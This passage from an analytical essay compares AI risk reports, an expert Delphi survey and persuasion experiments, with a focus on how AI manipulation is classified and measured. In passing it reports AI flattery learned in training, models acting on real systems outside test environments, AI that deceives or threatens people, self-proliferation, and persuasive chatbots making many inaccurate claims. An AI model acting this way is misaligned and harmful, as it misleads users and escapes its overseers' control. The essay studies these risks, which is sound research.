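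Separate headings for manipulation and reliance let a catalogue include harms that involve no manipulation, such as a clinician losing a skill through disuse. As in the MIT taxonomy, they also suit separate remedies. For reliance, some researchers suggest "reliance drills", in which an employer checks whether staff depend too heavily on an AI system.

However, the split also divides the evidence between sections. For example, one experiment, in which people wrote about social media with help from a biased AI assistant, appears in both. The manipulation section reports that beliefs shifted by 13 percentage points and that fewer than 30% of participants detected the bias, while the autonomy section uses the experiment to illustrate automation bias.

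More seriously, the executive summary may make manipulation look rarer than it is. It describes real-world manipulation as documented but not yet widespread, which is mainly a judgement about deliberate misuse. Companion apps, which have tens of millions of users, appear in the summary under autonomy, where manipulation is not mentioned. A minister who reads only the summary could easily conclude that AI manipulates few people, when the evidence supports only the conclusion that few people are known to have fallen for malicious campaigns.

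Unplanned flattery is also oddly placed. Bengio and colleagues discuss it under malicious use, where they explain that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users. "Malfunctions" would be a more natural heading if nobody intended the flattery.

### From public opinion to private conversation

The 2025 edition called the subject "Manipulation of public opinion" and dealt mainly with fake text, images and video. Propagandists once had to choose between quantity and quality, and AI largely removed that trade-off. Bengio pointed out that several steps lie between wanting to manipulate the public and having an effect on society. There was strong evidence that AI could make the content but little about the later steps, which Bengio attributed to a lack of research rather than to proof that campaigns fail. In one review of 99 studies of fake news, only eight tried to measure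 its direct effects, and those generally found that it spread little outside particular groups of users.

By 2026 the focus had moved to conversations between one person and one chatbot. This fits how people now use AI and brings in flattery and emotional exploitation, which hardly belong under public opinion. But the effects on public debate now get less space. The 2025 edition discussed the "liar's dividend" (the benefit a guilty person gets from being able to dismiss real evidence as AI-made) and social media algorithms that favour engagement over accuracy. The 2026 section on manipulation gives the erosion of public trust little more than a sentence.

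The General Assembly established the United Nations panel in 2025. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member panel. Its July 2026 report is preliminary, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. The panel likewise separates these subjects, placing persuasion and manipulation under information and democracy, and companion chatbots under autonomy and child safety.

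The panel is more confident than Bengio and colleagues on some points. It states that false claims are as persuasive as true ones, a question Bengio and colleagues consider poorly understood. It also states that deepfakes have heavily influenced elections, although it acknowledges when discussing the cases that experts disagree about the role of AI in them.

### Five areas of risk and a rule for priorities

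The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published the assessment *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* in November 2026. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led contributors from universities, Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, and organisations in other countries. The assessment leaves out military uses and groups the remaining risks into five areas by what they damage. The table condenses its ratings and notes where manipulation comes up.

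| Area | Evidence | Severity | Where manipulation comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Many incidents, growing fast; strong for fraud and cyberattacks | Substantial harm; incident numbers rising rapidly | Scammers who imitate trusted people |
| Information integrity | False content keeps spreading; detection is unreliable | Substantial harm with a growing reach | Deepfakes and misleading narratives |
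| Critical systems | More high-risk uses; growing risk of failure and overreliance | Increasing harm, potentially significant | Hardly at all |
| Social cognition and structure | Effects on jobs, education and thinking are still emerging | Limited so far, but accumulating | Chatbots that affect judgement and emotional dependence |
| Catastrophic and existential | Mainly capability tests and expert opinion | Harm starting to appear, potentially severe | AI systems that deceive or threaten people |

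Qiao and colleagues consider the first three areas the most pressing at present. They rate evidence and severity in short descriptions without a scale, and the two ratings partly overlap. In the first row, a rising number of incidents counts towards both. The incident numbers come from an OECD database of media reports, and Qiao and colleagues warn that an increase in recorded incidents may not mean that more incidents are occurring. The severity rating may therefore partly reflect how much journalists write about AI.

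Manipulation appears in four of the five areas. Under misuse, Qiao and colleagues describe criminals who used AI-generated voices to impersonate senior US officials and get access to accounts, information or money. Under information integrity, they describe a fake video in which the candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw from Ireland's 2025 presidential election. Both are deliberate deception, but the impersonation mainly threatens particular victims, while the video mainly threatens public debate.

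Qiao and colleagues place companion chatbots under social cognition, along with youth unemployment and exam results. This is the only area whose current harm they rate as limited, so influence that builds up through conversation gets a lower rating than deepfakes, although nobody has compared how much harm the two do.

To set priorities, they judge particular situations instead of whole areas. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how little time remains to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. The two together point to one of four responses:

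| | Limited, correctable consequences | Widespread or lasting consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Rapid response, such as warnings and help for victims | Testing before release, and ways to intervene afterwards, such as a shutdown |
| **Less urgent** | Routine management and periodic review | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment |

The rule has no numerical thresholds, so two officials could easily put the same situation in different categories. It also has no separate criterion for probability, so an unlikely catastrophe can get the strictest treatment if it would leave little time to react, much as it would in a ranking by worst case.

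Under the rule, the earlier example of the lonely man who pays for a flattering companion requires a rapid response if a swindler is behind the flattery, but long-term monitoring if a product learned to flatter in training and is slowly affecting millions of customers. This seems sensible, but monitoring only works if someone can measure dependence, and the companies hold most of the data.

The Irish video is harder to classify. Testing before release seems to fit, because there was little time before the vote and an election is hard to rerun. But in practice, people reported the video and the platform removed it, which is a rapid response.

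### Where the two reports agree and differ

Both assessments conclude that people already use AI to deceive others, that companion chatbots need watching, and that catastrophic risks are uncertain but too serious to ignore. Neither gives probabilities for its main risks. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Qiao and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report on companions and cyberattacks, and at least one expert, Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, contributed to both.

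Bengio and colleagues group risks mainly by how they arise and leave governments to set priorities. Qiao and colleagues group risks by what they damage and recommend responses, including caution about research that could lead to superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist.

They also disagree about false and manipulative content. Qiao and colleagues see substantial harm from it, while Bengio and colleagues see little proof of widespread manipulation. The Chinese-led report is later, but that explains little of the disagreement, since its examples of voice impersonation and the Irish video both come from 2025. The two groups seem to be looking for different things. Qiao and colleagues treat the circulation of a fake video as harm in itself and offer no evidence that it changed any votes, while Bengio and colleagues look for changes in what people believe or do.

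The publication dates matter more for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues wrote that systems at the time lacked the capabilities to pose this risk. Later, Qiao and colleagues could cite reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in July and August 2026 about models that had affected real systems outside their test environments. These incidents fell well short of a permanent loss of control, but they make the earlier reassurance less convincing.

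### Acting early or waiting

The International AI Safety Report exists mainly because of the evidence dilemma, in which policymakers risk bad rules if they act early and harm if they wait. The United Nations panel's version includes only the risk of waiting, which is that it may be too late to decide by the time the evidence exists. This leaves out the damage a bad rule can do. For example, a hasty ban on companion chatbots would also take them away from people whose loneliness they relieve.

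Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that companion apps will do harm worth 40, and that a rule preventing all of it would lose benefits worth 10. Acting now is worth 0.3 × 40 − 10 = 2. The government could also wait for a study and adopt the rule only if the study finds harm. If half the harm happens during the wait, waiting is worth 0.3 × (20 − 10) = 3. Waiting is slightly better because the government keeps those benefits if the apps turn out to be harmless.

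This assumes that the study would detect the harm. If it had only a 50% chance of doing so, waiting would be worth 1.5, and acting now would be better. The difficulty of detecting a harm can therefore be a reason to act sooner. But this conclusion is sensitive to the estimated chance of harm. If that chance were 25% rather than 30%, acting now would be worth nothing and waiting would be worth 1.25, and there may be no good way to tell 25% from 30%.

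An easier first step would be to require companies to give researchers access to usage data. This would address one of the main causes of the delay that Bengio and colleagues identify, though it would not settle whether the apps are harmful.

### Harms that are hard to observe

Neither report formally orders risks by strength of evidence, but Qiao and colleagues come close by calling the three areas with the most documented harm the most pressing. Such an order might rank manipulation too low.

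People who lose money to a voice-cloning scam usually find out, though some are too embarrassed to report it. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, people who are manipulated are not fully aware of it, so many will never report it. Suppose that 10,000 people are scammed and 40% report it, while chatbots manipulate 100,000 people into bad purchases and 1% realise and report it. The records would show 4,000 scams and 1,000 cases of manipulation, although manipulation affected ten times as many people.

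The 1% figure for AI's share of flagged content has a similar weakness. It excludes unflagged content and private conversations, and may also miss AI-written posts that pass as human. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, participants mistook an AI system's text for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation.

Experiments partly correct for this, because comparison with a control group can reveal influence that the participants never noticed. AI propaganda has to spread in public to have a large effect, and thorough searches for signs of this have found few, which is a good reason to lower estimates of the danger. Outside researchers have not been able to search private conversations in the same way. Ordering risks by strength of evidence therefore probably underrates slow influence by chatbots and companion apps, but may be fairly accurate for public propaganda campaigns.

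## Surveys that ask experts to rank the risks

When there are few records of harm, researchers can ask specialists how likely and how bad each harm would be, and rank the risks by their answers. Saeri and colleagues did this in late 2025 for the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy. The subdomain that includes persuasion tied for first on severity, while the one that includes emotional dependence on chatbots came 20th. The experts gave a different order when asked which risks concerned them most.

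### The panel and its three rounds

The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers in between. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. After giving their first ratings, participants saw charts of the group's answers, other participants' written reasons and AI-generated summaries of those reasons, and could then revise their ratings. This helps remove disagreements that arise only because experts read a definition differently. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

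Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, found through referrals and a database of researchers and conference attendees, and 163 of them took part. They also recruited through professional networks and a public form where people could nominate themselves, and probably about two in five of the panel came through these routes. Everyone needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The panel came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. Universities employed 45%, and only nine people worked for a frontier AI company. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it had no influence on the data or analysis.

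Participants rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Differences between the ratings of two risks therefore partly reflect differences in who rated them.

### The severity scale

The study, by MIT FutureTech, asked experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over 2025–2030. Experts divided 100 points among five levels, once for "business as usual", with no extra measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations.

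The scale describes each level for ten areas of harm. Three of them are enough to show how it works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
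| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The other seven areas are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, and privacy. If a risk could do several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level that applied.

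No level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The catastrophic level originally began at $10 billion, but Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. One participant in the main survey asked which level to choose for a loss in the gap.

### The five most severe risks

For each risk, Saeri and colleagues averaged the experts' points and calculated a mean severity from 1 to 5. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

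| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, or AI races | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

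The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years under business as usual. With mitigations, all 24 stayed at 5% or more, but only five stayed above 10%: three of the risks in the table, plus environmental harm at 12% and inequality and unemployment at 11%.

Mitigations lowered mean severity by between 0.36 and 0.53 for every risk. The chance of catastrophe fell most for risks that started high, perhaps because people know how to reduce them, or only because they had further to fall. Mitigations also changed the ranking. Environmental harm is not in the top five under business as usual, but it ties for the highest chance of catastrophe with mitigations. Only 34 people rated it, so its rank is less certain than most.

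The list mixes hazards with harms. An AI race harms people indirectly, by leading companies to release unsafe systems that then cause other harms on the list. Several participants made this point in their comments. An expert who expects a race to end in a bioweapon could reasonably count the same deaths under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons.

### What the mean leaves out

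MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the calculation, which multiplies each level by its probability and adds the results. Two hypothetical risks show how much information this loses.

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 5% | 10% | 35% | 35% | 15% |
| Risk B | 0% | 5% | 50% | 40% | 5% |

The mean for A is 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.45, and the mean for B is 0.05 × 2 + 0.50 × 3 + 0.40 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.45. But A is three times as likely to be catastrophic, at 15% against 5%, while B is more likely to do at least substantial harm, at 95% against 85%. How the two risks rank therefore depends on which of these figures is used.

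The same thing happens in the real results, where dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both score 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe are 21.5% and 16.6%.

Mean severity also treats every step on the scale as equal, although the losses grow much larger with each step. If a minor harm costs $100,000, a substantial one $10 million, a severe one $1 billion and a catastrophic one $100 billion, the expected loss is about $15.4 billion for A and $5.4 billion for B, and nearly all of each total comes from the catastrophic level. Mean severity therefore looks like the expected loss in a standard risk calculation but is a different measure. It has the advantage that a few very high estimates of catastrophe cannot decide the whole ranking.

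Only 0.05 separates the first-ranked risk from the fifth, and moving five points out of 100 from "substantial" to "severe" would close that gap. It would be safer to call these five risks a leading group than to say that one is worse than another.

Ranking the risks by the chance of catastrophe would separate the paper's five. False information would fall to seventh at best, behind the other four, misalignment (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%). MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, the online version of the results, sorts risks by this figure by default. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, describes the five as the risks "most likely to produce the most severe harms". That description fits false information poorly if the most severe harms are catastrophes.

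### Where manipulation comes

The survey has no category for manipulation, because the MIT taxonomy has none. Here are the seven subdomains in which manipulation can appear:

| Subdomain | Raters | Place by mean severity | Share naming it a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | Joint 1st | 21.6% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 96 | Outside top five | 22.1% |
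| Loss of consensus reality | 112 | Outside top five | 21.6% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 93 | Outside top five | Outside top five |
| Loss of human agency | 127 | Outside top five | Outside top five |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | Outside top five | Outside top five |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 111 | 20th | 8th |

The top ranking of dangerous capabilities does not show that experts rank manipulation first. The category includes "persuasion and manipulation", but also weapons development, cyber-offence, AI development and self-proliferation (AI systems spreading copies of themselves). Since experts were to score each category by its highest level of harm, a danger as large as a bioweapon can determine the score for the whole category.

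Suppose, for illustration, that weapons and cyberattacks have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, persuasion 4% and self-proliferation 4%, all independently. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.96, or about 22%, close to the 21.5% the panel gave the whole category. Without persuasion it would still be 18%, so the panel's estimate is compatible with quite a low opinion of the danger from persuasion. The comments suggest that most raters were thinking of other risks. Saeri and colleagues chose five comments to represent this category, and only two mention persuasion or manipulation, both in lists with cyberattacks and biology.

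False information is not a clean measure of manipulation either. Its definition covers AI systems that spread falsehoods "inadvertently", while deliberate campaigns fall under disinformation. Oddly, the accidental category ranked higher, and the raters may not have kept to the definition. One justified a high score by citing the cost of scams, and another cited governments that use falsehoods to stay in power. The score of 3.44 therefore probably reflects some concern about deliberate deception. The two categories also had different raters, 71 for false information and 96 for disinformation, so one panel may simply have been more pessimistic than the other.

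### Harms that the scale doesn't count

The scale covers ten areas of harm, and neither autonomy nor psychological harm is among them. It counts outcome harms and mostly leaves out process harms. If a chatbot covertly steered ten million people into worse choices, for example, the scale would count the money they lost, any injuries, and perhaps a violation of their rights, but not the interference with their decisions.

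Participants who worried about those effects had to express them as harms the scale counted. One who rated loss of human agency cited suicides linked to emotional reliance on chatbots, which are physical harm. Another, who rated overreliance, cited lawyers who filed court documents containing invented material, which could cost $10,000 in a single case. This approach covers deaths and legal bills, but leaves out a person who has become dependent on a companion app without being injured or losing money.

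This may be one reason why overreliance came 20th. Experts gave even the lowest-ranked risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe with mitigations in place, so the low rank does not mean they thought the harm trivial. Nor is it a judgement on how much dependence matters to the people who become dependent.

Political manipulation has the opposite problem, because it appears in more than one place on the scale. Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns are rated only "minor" under democratic norms, but coordinated attacks such as nationwide disinformation are rated "severe" under toxic or malicious content. An expert who follows the instruction to use the highest level should choose "severe", while one who thinks of elections and reads only the column on democracy will choose "minor". These ratings are two levels apart, while the leading five risks are 0.05 apart on the same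 scale.

### Severity and concern

Saeri and colleagues separately asked all respondents to choose the three of all 24 risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by power centralisation at 23.5% and disinformation, surveillance and influence at 22.1%. Loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities were next at 21.6% each. If people had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5%.

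Disinformation, loss of consensus reality and overreliance rank higher here than on severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may be more salient, or that people care about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The second explanation fits overreliance well. One participant who chose it described setting aside risks that institutions would probably learn to handle, such as data leaks, in favour of ones that would be hard to reverse, which is a sensible criterion but a different one from severity.

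The concern ranking counts how many people put a risk in their top three, not how strongly they feel about it, so a risk that everyone considers fourth-worst would score zero. Disinformation's half-point lead over the next two risks amounts to only one or two people.

### How category boundaries change the order

The survey by Saeri and colleagues splits manipulation of public opinion between disinformation, which covers deliberate campaigns, and loss of consensus reality, which covers personalised misinformation that leaves people without shared facts. They acknowledge that the survey labels such linked risks separately. It is unclear how experts would have ranked the two as a single risk.

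The share for a category combining disinformation (22.1%) and loss of consensus reality (21.6%) would depend on how many people chose both. It would be 43.7% if nobody did, and 22.1% if everyone who chose loss of consensus reality also chose disinformation. For the combined category to stay behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%, at least 16.9% of respondents would have to have chosen both, or about 78% of those who chose loss of consensus reality. That much overlap seems unlikely with three choices among 24 risks, so the combined category would probably have come first.

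But weapons could also be merged with dangerous capabilities, since Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both. The combined category would have between 26.8% and 48.4% and could easily regain first place. Neither merger is obviously more natural than the other, and people who had chosen both of the merged risks would have used their spare choice on something else.

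Splitting a category tends to lower its rank when people choose only a few top concerns. But a broad category contains more ways for something to go badly wrong, so experts who score each category by its highest level of severity should score it at least as high as its worst part. The survey divides manipulation when counting concerns, which tends to lower its rank. Where manipulation is part of a broader category with a high severity score, nobody can tell how much of that score is due to manipulation.

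Saeri and colleagues say in their design notes that they chose the MIT taxonomy partly because its categories were meant to be mutually exclusive and to cover every risk. Elsewhere they rightly note that the categories overlap in practice. In a follow-up survey, the same experts could rate persuasion by itself, with separate ratings for deliberate campaigns, commercial products and AI systems acting against their operators.

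### Who joined, and how good they are at forecasting

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may worry about them more than other experts do, and that participants may have been especially worried about the fields they rated. Pessimism shared equally by all participants would make the probabilities too high without changing the order of the risks. The order would also change if specialists exaggerated the risks in their own field and some fields attracted more alarmed specialists than others.

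The panellists are specialists in AI risk, who may not be good forecasters. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which domain experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting did. They argue that telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. This is a fair reason to use the panel to compare risks, but it gives little support to the panel's percentage estimates.

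They also report that the panel's estimates agree with those on forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. By that standard, an estimate of 20% would agree with a forecast of 2%, yet the difference could determine whether a government requires safeguards.

An average can also hide disagreement. If the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 20%, everybody may have said 20%, or a fifth of the panel may have said 90% and the rest 2.5%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as dangerous capabilities and misalignment. The confidence intervals show only how precisely the survey measured the panel's average, so the true probability could lie outside them.

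Readers cannot add up the risks to get an overall chance of catastrophe, because that chance depends on how often the catastrophes would occur together. Eighteen independent risks at 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. If the catastrophes always occurred together, the chance would be no more than that of the most likely one, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for a combined figure and warn against inferring one.

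The paper describes its results as expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". But its discussion section compares the 10% figure with the limits that safety frameworks set for dams and similar hazards, and calls 10% intolerable. The comparison only works if 10% is roughly the real chance. A much lower figure might still justify stronger safeguards, but that would need a separate argument.

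### Who is vulnerable and who should act

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups, from developers to the general public, are to each risk and how responsible each group is for addressing it. They rated users and people affected by AI decisions as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk. They assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Of the 14 economic sectors they considered, they rated the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications, as extremely vulnerable to disinformation.

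Some participants disagreed with this assessment for manipulation. One argued that programmers, chief executives and ministers are as easy to manipulate as anyone else, so the organisations that build and regulate AI are vulnerable too. Another thought that many people already get poor information from mainstream sources such as television news, so AI can do them only limited additional harm.

### Wording and time horizon

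The second participant's point shows that the severity question did not say what to compare the harm with. A participant rating a different risk asked whether to rate the total harm or only what AI adds to a world without it. The choice matters a great deal for manipulation, which is much older than AI. One rater of the category on consensus reality reasoned from the deaths and costs of wars, trade disputes and disagreements during the Covid pandemic. By that count, the loss of shared facts is already catastrophic. A rater who accepted the same facts but counted only the harm AI caused could rate it several levels lower.

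Losses are similarly hard to rate when they come with gains. A participant pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole became richer.

The definition of catastrophe also affects the probabilities. In forecasting tournaments that Saeri and colleagues cite, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below the panel's figures. One of those tournaments used a threshold of 800 million deaths, while the panel used one million deaths or $100 billion. Much of the gap may come from these definitions, and it is impossible to say how much comes from differences between the forecasters.

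Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year period because a shorter one would tie experts too closely to current systems and a longer one would add uncertainty. The choice favours some risks over others. For example, scams might cause a steady loss of $9 billion a year, while an attack might have a 2% chance each year of killing more than a million people. Over one year, the scams are "severe" and only the attack could be catastrophic. Over 12 years, the scams cost $108 billion, which is certain to count as catastrophic if losses accumulate, while the attack has about a 22% chance of happening. Lengthening the period from one year to 12 therefore reverses their order when they are ranked by chance of catastrophe.

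At least one participant added up losses in this way, arguing that AI-assisted scams already exceed a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Most of the fraud panel cannot have agreed, because fraud did not rank near the top. They may have doubted the estimate or assumed that the scale referred to single events.

A five-year window is most likely to miss the harm from slow forms of manipulation. A participant who chose overreliance as a top concern said it "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". If so, most of the damage would come after 2030, and an expert could correctly give overreliance a low score even while expecting the eventual damage to be enormous.

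## Experiments on how well AI persuades

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey had to guess how far AI can change what people think and do. Researchers can measure this directly, at least for short conversations, by randomly assigning people to a persuasive chatbot or a control group and comparing the groups.

*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on 7 December, covers two years of research on AI persuasion, with dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants. AISI concludes that AI can beat human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. Nearly 77,000 people took part in a single project with AISI on the political opinions of British adults, so most of the participants seem to come from one kind of experiment, and the evidence is probably narrower than it looks.

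### What makes political chatbots persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Science* in December 2025, reports three experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers recruited 76,977 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

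The effect is the difference between this group's average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means that average agreement was 10 points higher on the scale, not that 10% of people changed sides.

The average effect was 9.4 points. Conversation worked 41% to 52% better than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive:

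| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.43 |

Researchers trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most, then used it to choose among draft replies. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. People can therefore build a persuasive chatbot without using one of the largest models, and safeguards at the leading companies would not stop them.

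Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better than the seven other instructions tested. Two well-known techniques did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could: moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions about the listener's experience. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

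As the AI became more persuasive, it became less accurate. An AI fact-checker, which the researchers validated against professionals, rated 81% of all claims accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 points on people who initially disagreed. In those conditions the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The overall average was 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

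The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it was no more persuasive. However, this instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test. AIhub reports that in a related study of voters in three countries, chatbots made mostly accurate claims, but those supporting right-leaning candidates made inaccurate claims more often than those supporting left-leaning candidates.

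### Does it help to know the listener?

Many descriptions of AI manipulation assume that a system becomes much more persuasive once it has information about its target. The best-known evidence for this is in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. A later version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. In the preprint, 820 participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and some of these opponents had personal information about the participant they were debating.

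When GPT-4 had that information, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent were 81.7% higher than in debates between humans. If the chance had been 50% against a human, it would have been about 65% against GPT-4. Without the information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.31). Having the information did not make human debaters detectably more persuasive.

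This is weaker evidence for personalisation than it looks, because the 95% confidence interval for the main result is wide, from 26% to 161%. Also, two results may not differ significantly from each other even when only one of them is statistically significant.

The gain of 0.43 points in the *Science* experiments was measured with a far larger sample and several methods, including training on people's attitudes, demographics and politics. None of the methods added a full point, probably because people reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation, so even a chatbot that starts with no personal information can soon adapt to them. Neither project tested what a system could do with years of private messages. But on this evidence, a catalogue overstates the importance of profiling if it treats it as the main source of AI's persuasive power.

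### AI against debaters and canvassers

Campaigns already employ skilled persuaders, so an AI's ability to beat an average person is weak evidence of the danger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore tested leading AI models against people with proven skill in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Their four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The first three experiments used political statements and the same 0 to 100 scale as before.

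| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific users | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours, partly with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
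| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

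The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. The limit changed length, speed and number of claims together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The case that the number of claims matters also rests on a comparison of 13 groups of conversations, in which the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

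The experiment's rules may have exaggerated the AI's lead over humans. Nobody could paste in text, and the humans could not start typing until their partner had replied. A real campaign worker can keep a file of prepared answers or use AI to write them.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, and 2,782 people rated the political statements once more. Among them, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. So a single conversation with AI can still have a small effect months later. The worst scenarios in the catalogues involve a permanent change in what a society believes, which would require something stronger or more frequent than one conversation.

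### Getting people to act

People can report a change of opinion on a questionnaire without acting on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could also get people to act. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults, who talked for about seven minutes with an AI promoting one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

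The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. People in the first experiment also gave more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition.

The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few combinations, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but a second finding supports the same conclusion. Of eight strategies, instructions to supply facts about the issue were among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies got the most signatures, at 23.7 points.

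One explanation is that the AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not support the petition, and produced signatures mainly among people who already did. Someone who agrees with a cause but has not signed needs prompting more than persuading. An election campaign could gain a good deal by prompting its own supporters to act, without changing anyone's mind, and experiments that measure only opinions would miss this effect.

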